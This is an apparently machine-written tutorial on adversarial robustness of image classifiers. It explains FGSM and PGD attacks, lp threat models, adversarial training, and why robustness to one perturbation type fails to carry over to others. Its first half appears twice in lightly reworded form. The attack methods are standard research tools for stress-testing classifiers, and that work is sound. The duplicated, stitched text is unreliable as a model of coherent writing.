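# Why Robustness to One Adversary Does Not Carry Over to Others: Adversarial Evaluation of Image Classifiers

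## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Engineers train the network by showing it labelled pictures and adjusting its parameters, the millions of numbers that determine its output, until it labels most of the pictures correctly. A classifier that does very well on new photographs may still fail on copies of them that somebody has slightly and deliberately altered. An adversarial example is an altered copy that the model gets wrong but a person would still label correctly. The adversary is the person or program that makes the alterations, and an attack is the procedure for making them.

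Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cite stop signs that a classifier mistook for speed limit signs and altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes. Adversarial examples also matter for reasons other than security. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that random testing can hardly distinguish a system that fails once in a billion cases from one that never fails. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure, while a deliberate search is much more likely to find it.

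### Finding an adversarial example

The term "adversarial example" dates from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network return a wrong label of their choosing. For a picture $x$, a classifier $f$ and a chosen label $l$, the task is to find the change $r$ that minimises the length $\|r\|_2$ subject to $f(x+r)=l$, while keeping every value of $x+r$ between 0 and 1 so that the result is still a valid picture. They solved this approximately with a general-purpose optimiser and succeeded on every picture they tried, usually with changes too small to see.

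The direction of a change to an image matters far more than its size, and random noise similar in size to an adversarial change does almost nothing. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced the targeted network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

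Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why and gave a much cheaper way to find the direction. Training relies on a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of the loss lists how fast it rises as each input to the calculation changes. An engineer in training takes the gradient with respect to the parameters and moves them against it, to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves the parameters alone, takes the gradient of the same loss with respect to the pixel values, and moves the pixels along it, to push the loss up. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the parameters, $y$ for the correct label, $L$ for the loss and $\varepsilon$ for the size of the step, the attack replaces $x$ with

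$$x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) raises each pixel value by $\varepsilon$ if that increases the loss and lowers it by $\varepsilon$ otherwise.

Such tiny steps do damage because their effects add up across the image. A linear model multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average magnitude $m$, shifting every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the total by $\varepsilon m n$. This effect grows with $n$, while no pixel value changes by more than $\varepsilon$. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a shift of 0.01 in each moves the total by about 31 times the average weight. If the shifts had random signs and the weights had equal magnitude, most of the shifts would cancel and the total would typically move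 by about half of one weight. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply, and the results of their attack supported this. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, one of their MNIST networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

### Threat models, perturbation sets and budgets

An adversary with no restrictions can always succeed, for example by replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which is a stated set of assumptions about the adversary's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence because without one no experiment could contradict the claim.

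An attacker may aim for any wrong label or for one particular wrong label. The difference matters in malware detection, for example, where the defender may worry only about malicious programs classified as harmless, not about the reverse.

A white-box attacker has full access to the model's parameters, and so to its gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. Grey-box access falls in between. Researchers usually test with white-box access because, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains, it permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measurement. Cryptographers have long made a similar assumption, that the attacker knows how the system works and lacks only the key. Carlini and colleagues add that a model that withstands white-box attacks also withstands black-box ones, but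 that the converse does not always hold.

Capability is the part that most concerns robustness to several adversaries. The perturbation set, written $S$, contains all the altered versions of an input that the adversary may use. For images, researchers usually define it by limiting the size of the change $\delta$ under an $\ell_p$ norm. Three norms are common:

- $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$, the largest change to any single pixel value;
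- $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, the ordinary Euclidean length;
- $\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|$, the sum of the absolute changes.

The budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest perturbation size the adversary may use, so the perturbation set contains every $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$. Some researchers define the set by rotations or colour changes instead of a norm.

The choice of norm changes what the adversary can do. CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour pictures in ten classes, has two customary budgets: 8/255 under $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 under $\ell_2$, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted both for its public leaderboard. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, which is within the $\ell_\infty$ budget but exceeds the $\ell_2$ budget. Shifting a single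 value by 0.5 fits the $\ell_2$ budget exactly but is about sixteen times the $\ell_\infty$ budget.

Budgets have to be small enough that the correct label does not change. Under $\ell_\infty$ with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the adversary can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, so an evaluation that reports better-than-chance accuracy at that budget is faulty. Much smaller budgets already reduce accuracy substantially. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the best-performing networks of one modest architecture kept 46.95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. Random guessing among the ten classes would score 10%. Because accuracy depends so heavily on the attack, a robust accuracy means little unless its norm and budget are reported with it.

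### Adversarial risk and adversarial training

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a given attack. The ideal quantity behind robust accuracy is the adversarial risk, the expected worst-case loss over the perturbation set:

$$R(\theta; S) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

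For each picture $x$ with label $y$, the adversary chooses the change $\delta$ in $S$ that maximizes the loss, and $R$ is the average of this maximum loss over the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of pictures. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, then $1 - R$ is the model's accuracy against the best possible attack within $S$.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took this risk as the thing to minimise:

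$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation attacks a fixed network, and the outer minimisation trains the network against that attack. Adversarial training alternates between the two. For each batch of pictures, the trainer attacks the current network, then updates its parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained this way with FGSM, and cut their MNIST network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that, at larger budgets, networks trained on single-step examples learned to handle only those examples and had no robustness to attacks that took more steps.

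Their own attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps where FGSM takes one large one. Starting from a random point in the perturbation set, it repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $x^t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{x+S}$ is the projection, which moves any point outside the perturbation set to the nearest point inside it. For $\ell_\infty$, this means clipping each value to its allowed range. Suppose a pixel starts at 100 on the usual 0-to-255 scale, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2, so the pixel must stay between 92 and 108. If it is at 107 and the gradient there is positive, the step takes it to 109 and the projection brings it back to 108. The attack does this to every value at once, then computes a new gradient at the new image, because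 the direction that raises the loss may have changed.

Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with seven PGD steps per image and reached a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares current robust models with ordinarily trained networks of matched architecture and finds that adversarial training still substantially reduces clean accuracy. The top entry in the excerpted RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The budget has hardly changed since the work of Mądry and colleagues, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*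 (2026) also uses 8/255.

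## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Engineers train the network by showing it labelled pictures and adjusting its parameters, the millions of numbers that determine its output, until it labels most of them correctly. A classifier that does very well on new photographs may still fail on copies that someone has deliberately altered slightly. An altered copy that the model gets wrong, but that a person would still judge correctly, is an adversarial example. The person or program that makes the alterations is the adversary, and the procedure for making them is an attack.

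Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cite stop signs that a classifier mistook for speed limit signs and altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes. Adversarial evaluation also matters outside security. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that random testing can hardly distinguish a system that fails once in a billion cases from one that never fails, since a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure. A deliberate search is much more likely to find it.

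### Finding an adversarial example

The term "adversarial example" dates from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network return a wrong label of their choosing. For a picture $x$, a classifier $f$ and a chosen label $l$, the task is to find the change $r$ that minimises the length $\|r\|_2$ subject to $f(x+r)=l$, while keeping every value of $x+r$ between 0 and 1 so that the result is still a valid picture. They solved this approximately with a general-purpose optimiser and succeeded on every picture they tried, with changes that were hard to see.

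Random noise lowers accuracy far less than adversarial changes do, even when the noise is much larger, because the direction of a change matters far more than its size. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the adversarial changes had a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel and reduced the attacked network's accuracy to zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, yet about half of them were still classified correctly.

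Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why and gave a much cheaper way to find the direction. Training relies on a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of the loss lists how fast it rises as each input to the calculation changes. An engineer in training takes the gradient with respect to the parameters and moves them against it, to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves the parameters alone, takes the gradient of the same loss with respect to the pixel values, and moves the pixels along it, to push the loss up. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the parameters, $y$ for the correct label, $L$ for the loss and $\varepsilon$ for the size of the step, the attack replaces $x$ with

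$$x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) raises each pixel value by $\varepsilon$ if that increases the loss and lowers it by $\varepsilon$ otherwise.

Such small changes can greatly alter a model's output because their effects add up. A linear model multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have an average magnitude $m$, shifting every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the total by $\varepsilon m n$. This effect grows with $n$, even though no value changes by more than $\varepsilon$. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so shifting each by 0.01 moves the total by about 31 times the average weight magnitude. If the signs were random and the weights equal in magnitude, most of the shifts would cancel, and the total would typically move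 by about half the magnitude of one weight. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. Their experiments fit this argument. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, one of their MNIST networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

### Threat models, perturbation sets and budgets

An adversary with no limits can always succeed, for example by replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which states the assumptions about the adversary's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one there may be no experiment that could contradict the claim.

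An adversary may aim for any wrong label or for a particular one. In malware detection, for instance, the defender may worry only about malicious programs that pass as harmless.

A white-box attacker has full access to the model's parameters, and so to its gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. Researchers usually test with white-box attacks. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that white-box access permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measurement. Cryptographers have long also assumed that the enemy knows how the system works and lacks only the key. Carlini and colleagues add that robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse.

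Capability is where adversaries differ most from one another. The perturbation set, written $S$, contains all the altered versions of an input that the adversary may use. For images, researchers usually define it by limiting the size of the change $\delta$ under an $\ell_p$ norm. Three norms are common:

- $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$, the largest change to any single pixel value;
- $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, the ordinary Euclidean length;
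- $\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|$, the sum of the absolute changes.

The budget $\varepsilon$ is the maximum size of the perturbation, so the perturbation set contains every $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$. Some researchers define the set by rotations or changes of colour instead of a norm.

The choice of norm changes what the adversary can do. The customary budgets for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, are 8/255 under $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 under $\ell_2$, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted both for its public leaderboard. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 stays within the $\ell_\infty$ budget, but the change has an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, which exceeds the $\ell_2$ budget. Changing a single value by 0.5 just fits the $\ell_2$ budget but is about sixteen times the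 $\ell_\infty$ budget.

Budgets must be small enough that the correct label does not change. Under $\ell_\infty$ with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the adversary can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, so any reported accuracy above chance comes from a mistake in the evaluation. Accuracy also falls at much smaller budgets, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and budget. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), defended networks of one modest architecture kept 46.95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, where guessing would score 10%.

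### Adversarial risk and adversarial training

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a given attack. Behind robust accuracy stands an ideal quantity, the adversarial risk, which is the expected worst-case loss over the perturbation set:

$$R(\theta; S) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

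For each picture $x$ with label $y$, the adversary chooses the allowed change $\delta$ that gives the highest loss, and $R$ is the average of this loss over the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of pictures. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, $1 - R$ is the model's accuracy against the strongest possible attack within $S$.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took this risk as the thing to minimise:

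$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is an attack on a fixed network, and the outer minimisation is the training of a network against that attack. Adversarial training alternates between them. The trainer attacks the current network on a batch of pictures, updates the parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures with their correct labels, and repeats the process on the updated network. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained this way with FGSM, and reduced the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that, at larger budgets, networks trained on single-step examples learned to classify only those examples correctly and had no robustness to multi-step attacks.

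Their own attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps where FGSM takes one large one. Starting from a random point in the perturbation set, it repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $x^t$ is the altered picture after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{x+S}$ is the projection, which returns any point outside the perturbation set to the nearest point inside it. For $\ell_\infty$ this means clipping each value to its allowed range. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100 on the usual 0-to-255 scale, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. The value can then range from 92 to 108. If it is at 107 and its gradient is positive, the step takes it to 109 and the projection brings it back to 108. The attack does this to every value at once, then computes a new gradient at the new picture,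 because the direction that raises the loss may have changed.

Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps per picture in training to produce a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean pictures with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that robust models still have substantially lower clean accuracy than ordinary networks of the same architecture. The top CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The standard perturbation budget is still 8/255, which is also the default in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026).

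### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

The figures 56.1%, 50.0% and 45.8% describe one network and one perturbation set. Only the attacker's effort differs. Nobody can settle the matter by computing the true maximum, because for $\ell_p$ budgets the exact calculation is NP-hard, meaning in practice hopeless at scale, even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note. Evaluators therefore substitute an attack $A$, which returns one candidate $A(x)$ from the perturbation set. That candidate is among the points over which the maximum runs, so for every picture

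$$L(\theta, A(x), y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

Averaged over the test pictures, the measured risk can only be too low and the measured accuracy too high. If a model still classifies 60 of 100 pictures correctly after an attack, its accuracy on those 100 pictures against the best possible attack is at most 60%, because the attack may have missed adversarial examples within the budget for some of the 60.

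Testing against a weak attack can greatly overstate a defence's robustness. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, re-examined a competition-winning defence that passed each picture through a denoising network before classification. Its developers had tested it with adversarial examples made against the undefended classifier, and in a replication of that test it kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, with the same budget, accuracy fell to 0%. In other defences, the overestimate comes from gradient masking, where the model's gradients become useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist.

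Adversarial training did much better in the same study. Uesato and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network under PGD, then tried a gradient-free attack, which succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of the images. An upper bound that a very different attack barely lowers deserves more trust than one nobody has tried to lower, though this does not prove that 47% is the true figure. Even strong standard tests can overestimate robustness. RobustBench lists a model with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks, but a further attack has since reduced that to 73.10%.

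Other methods prove that no perturbation within the budget can change the label of a given picture. The share of pictures with such a proof is a lower bound on accuracy against the best attack. Croce and colleagues leave these methods out of their benchmark because the bounds often fall far below that accuracy.

### One adversary and the others

The maximum in the adversarial risk is taken only over $S$. Mądry and colleagues wrote of a guarantee against any allowed attack, meaning any attack that stays within $S$. Carlini and colleagues note that if a defence claims robustness to $\ell_2$ changes of a certain size, a successful $\ell_\infty$ attack that exceeds that $\ell_2$ size is useful research but does not break the defence, because the claim did not cover it.

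If one perturbation set lies wholly inside another, a model's accuracy against the best attack in the smaller set is at least as high as in the larger. The usual $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ sets for CIFAR-10 do not nest, as the grid of small shifts and the single large shift showed, so accuracy on one does not bound accuracy on the other. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, observe that defences built for one type of perturbation typically offer no guarantee against other types, and that greater robustness to one type has sometimes come with greater vulnerability to another.

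## Why resisting one kind of perturbation does not mean resisting another

### The shapes of the perturbation sets

Mathematicians call the set of all changes within a norm budget a ball, whatever its shape. With only two pixel values, the ℓ2 ball is a disc, the ℓ∞ ball is a square, and the ℓ1 ball is a square standing on one corner. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the differences become extreme. At the customary budgets, the corners of the ℓ∞ ball, which is a cube, lie far outside the ℓ2 ball, while the ℓ2 ball extends past the cube's faces, so neither ball contains the other.

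The ℓ1 ball differs from the cube even more. Its usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 12, enough to change a dozen values from 0 to 1, while the corners of the cube have an ℓ1 length of 96.4. Croce and Hein (2021) show in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* that, for images with $d$ values, neither ball contains the other whenever $\varepsilon_1$ lies between $\varepsilon_\infty$ and $d\,\varepsilon_\infty$. An evaluator would have to raise the ℓ1 budget eightfold, to about 96, for one ℓ1 test to cover the whole ℓ∞ set.

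These shapes explain why robustness to one kind of change need not carry over to another, but not why gaining one kind of robustness should reduce the other. A linear classifier is the simplest case that shows why.

### Linear classifiers and the dual norm

A linear classifier for two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, computes the score $w\cdot x+b$ from a list of weights $w$ and returns the sign of the score. Its margin on a picture with label $y$ is $y(w\cdot x+b)$, which is positive when the answer is right. An adversary who adds $\delta$ changes the margin by $y\,w\cdot\delta$, and the best choice of $\delta$ depends on the norm:

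- Under ℓ∞, every value should move by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight, as in the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues. The margin falls by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, which is $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$.
- Under ℓ1, moving a value costs the same wherever it is, so the whole budget should go on the value with the largest weight. The margin falls by $\varepsilon\max_i|w_i|$, which is $\varepsilon\|w\|_\infty$.
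- Under ℓ2, the adversary does best by moving straight along $w$, and the margin falls by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$.

In general

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\big(-y\,w\cdot\delta\big)=\varepsilon\,\|w\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual norm of $\|\cdot\|_p$. The result follows from Hölder's inequality. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) applies it to any differentiable loss by putting the gradient in place of $w$, which makes the sign step of FGSM the ℓ∞ case of a general rule.

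The classifier survives the attack if its margin exceeds $\varepsilon\|w\|_q$, so each norm favours different weights. Take two linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 pictures whose weights have the same ℓ2 length of 1. One puts all its weight on a single pixel value, and the other spreads it evenly over all 3,072. The standard budgets lower their margins by these amounts:

| Weights | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 |
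|---|---|---|---|
| All on one value | 0.03 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Spread over 3,072 values | 1.74 | 0.5 | 0.22 |

A pixel value cannot change by more than 1, so the 12 would be capped at 1 in practice, which is still several times the 0.22. The ℓ2 attack affects the two classifiers equally, but they rank in opposite orders under the other attacks.

An engineer who knows the attack can choose a classifier's weights to suit it. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) notes that, for data a linear classifier can separate, the most robust linear classifier for a given norm reaches a fixed margin with the smallest weights, measured in the dual norm. Drawing on earlier work on robust optimisation, *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) explains that training a standard linear classifier against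 worst-case changes amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on the dual norm of the weights. For ℓ∞ changes the penalty is the ℓ1 norm, which drives most weights to zero, while for ℓ1 changes it is the ℓ∞ norm, which evens the weights out.

They tested this on spam and on malicious PDF files, where the attacker wants to change as few words or keywords as possible. The classifier with evened-out weights lost accuracy most slowly as the number of changed features grew. Simulations in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) also support using the dual-norm penalty, though its advantage over an ordinary ℓ2 penalty against ℓ∞ attacks depends on the attack budget and the amount of data.

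Linear classifiers also show why ℓ2 often falls between the other two norms. If a flat boundary misses both the ℓ1 ball and the ℓ∞ ball around a picture, it also misses every point on a straight line between them. These points make up the convex hull of the two balls, the smallest convex set that contains both. Croce and Hein calculated how large an ℓ2 ball fits inside the hull, using a theorem from *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019). At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, the largest ℓ2 ball within the union of the two balls has a radius of about 0.22, well short of the customary 0.5, while the largest within the hull has a radius of about 0.6. A linear classifier that withstands the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks therefore also withstands the standard ℓ2 attack.

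Neural networks, though nonlinear, behave much like linear classifiers on this point. Croce and Hein trained the same network with several pairs of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 budgets. They chose the pairs so that the largest ℓ2 ball inside the convex hull of the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 balls stayed about the same size, while the radius of the largest ℓ2 ball inside their union varied from 0.13 to 0.44. The network's ℓ2 robustness was nearly the same each time, as expected if it depends on the hull.

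*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proves that for any one linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve of error against perturbation budget. But when the decision boundary is curved, different norms can give curves of different shapes, so a network that looks safe at one small budget in two norms may fail quite differently as the budgets grow.

### Mutually exclusive perturbations

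Nothing so far rules out a cleverer classifier, perhaps a very nonlinear one, that resists both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes. Tramèr and Boneh constructed a problem for which no such classifier exists. They took their data from a model that Tsipras and colleagues had used to show a conflict between clean and robust accuracy. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature $x_0$ and $d$ weak ones:

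$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}.$$

The weak features are drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean shifted very slightly towards the label. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much information the features together give about the label.

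Suppose that $d=10{,}000$, $\eta=0.02$ and $p_0=0.95$. One weak feature alone predicts the label with 50.8% accuracy. The sum of all the weak features has a mean of $200y$ and a standard deviation of 100. Its mean is two standard deviations from zero, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time. The strong feature alone is right 95% of the time.

Suppose one adversary can make ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.04 ($2\eta$) and another can make ℓ1 changes of up to 2. The table also includes a third classifier, which weights all the features to maximize clean accuracy.

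| Classifier | Clean | ℓ∞, 0.04 | ℓ1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| All features, best clean accuracy | 99.2% | 9% | 87% |

The ℓ∞ adversary pushes each weak feature 0.04 towards the wrong label. Over 10,000 features, this shifts the sum by 400, which moves its average from 200 on the correct side to 200 on the wrong side, and accuracy drops from 97.7% to 2.3%. The ℓ1 adversary can shift the sum by only 2 in total, which barely matters. The strong feature is vulnerable to the ℓ1 adversary instead. A shift of 0.04 cannot change the sign of a value that is $+1$ or $-1$, but an ℓ1 budget of 2 is exactly enough to turn $+1$ into $-1$, and the adversary does this to every input that the classifier had right. Using all the features improves accuracy on clean inputs but still leaves the classifier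 open to the ℓ∞ attack.

Theorem 1 shows that these failures are unavoidable. For an ℓ∞ budget of $2\eta$ and an ℓ1 budget of 2, every classifier has an average error of at least one half over the two attacks, so its accuracies against the two add up to at most 100%. A classifier that always answers $+1$ already reaches that total, with 50% against each. Tramèr and Boneh call two kinds of perturbation mutually exclusive when no classifier can beat the average accuracy of such a trivial classifier. The error bound also holds for an adversary who picks the worse of the two attacks for each input, because that adversary causes at least as much error as the average.

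The proof needs only two changes. One subtracts $2y\eta$ from every weak feature, which makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. The other replaces $x_0$ by $-x_0$. Applying the weak-feature change to an input labelled $+1$ leaves the strong feature pointing to $+1$ and makes the weak ones point to $-1$. Flipping the strong feature of an input labelled $-1$ gives the same combination. The two altered inputs follow exactly the same probability distribution, so a classifier cannot tell them apart. If it predicts $+1$ on such inputs with probability $p$, it is right with probability $p$ when the true label is $+1$ and $1-p$ when it is $-1$. The same reasoning holds with the labels exchanged, so its accuracies against the two changes add up to exactly 100%. Stronger attacks within the same budgets can only lower the total.

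In the worked example, the sum of weak features scores 2.3% under the weak-feature change and 97.7% when only the strong feature flips.

The same construction works for other pairs of dual norms, except ℓ2, which is its own dual. Under ℓ2, reversing all the weak features requires a change of length $2\eta\sqrt d=2\alpha$, whatever the number of features. In the example that length is 4, while flipping the strong feature requires a change of length 2. As the number of weak features grows, the change needed to reverse them shrinks under ℓ∞ and grows without limit under ℓ1.

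Exact exclusion also depends on the budgets. In another setting of the same model, with $\alpha=2$ and at least 200 weak features, Tramèr and Boneh cut the ℓ∞ budget from $2\eta$ to $1.5\eta$ and raised the ℓ1 budget to 3. A nonlinear classifier then keeps at least 65% accuracy against an adversary who may choose either attack. The classifier adds the weak features to three times the sign of the strong feature $x_0$. The ℓ1 adversary can flip that sign only once, however much it changes $x_0$, and any leftover budget has little effect on the many weak features. In this setting, an adversary who may mix the two kinds of change on the same input can still limit every classifier to 50% accuracy.

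### Rotations and translations

Robustness to norm-bounded perturbations can conflict in the same way with robustness to other kinds, such as small rotations and translations. Tramèr and Boneh model these by arranging the features on a grid, like pixels. The weak features are interchangeable, so shifting the image helps the adversary only by moving the strong feature. The adversary can move it to any of $N$ positions, where a translation of up to three pixels in each direction gives $N=7\times7=49$.

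A classifier can resist an adversary that moves the strong feature among $N$ positions by ignoring those positions and adding up the weak features elsewhere, but then a small ℓ∞ change reverses the sum. A classifier that relies on the strong feature resists ℓ∞ changes but fails when the feature moves. By Theorem 2, the average error over the two attacks is at least $\tfrac12-O(1/\sqrt N)$. The conflict is therefore nearly total when $N$ is large and weaker when it is small.

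The proof changes the model in one way, by letting the strong feature vary randomly around $+1$ or $-1$. Among 49 noisy weak features, some will by chance look very much like a strong feature that points to the wrong label. The adversary can swap one of those with the real strong feature. The result resembles an input whose strong feature points to the wrong label, up to a difference that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, and the rest of the proof follows that of Theorem 1.

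With 49 positions, $\alpha=2$ and at least 200 weak features, one classifier has an error below 10% against the ℓ∞ attack, and another has an error below 10% against the translations. But any single classifier has an average error of about 42.5% or more across the two attacks, according to a numerical estimate.

### Conflicts from curvature and colour

The conflict also arises without strong and weak features. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) introduced a task in which a classifier must say which of two spheres, one inside the other, a point lies on, so no point is ambiguous. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) proved that the best boundary for ℓ2 changes still differs from the best boundary for ℓ∞ changes.

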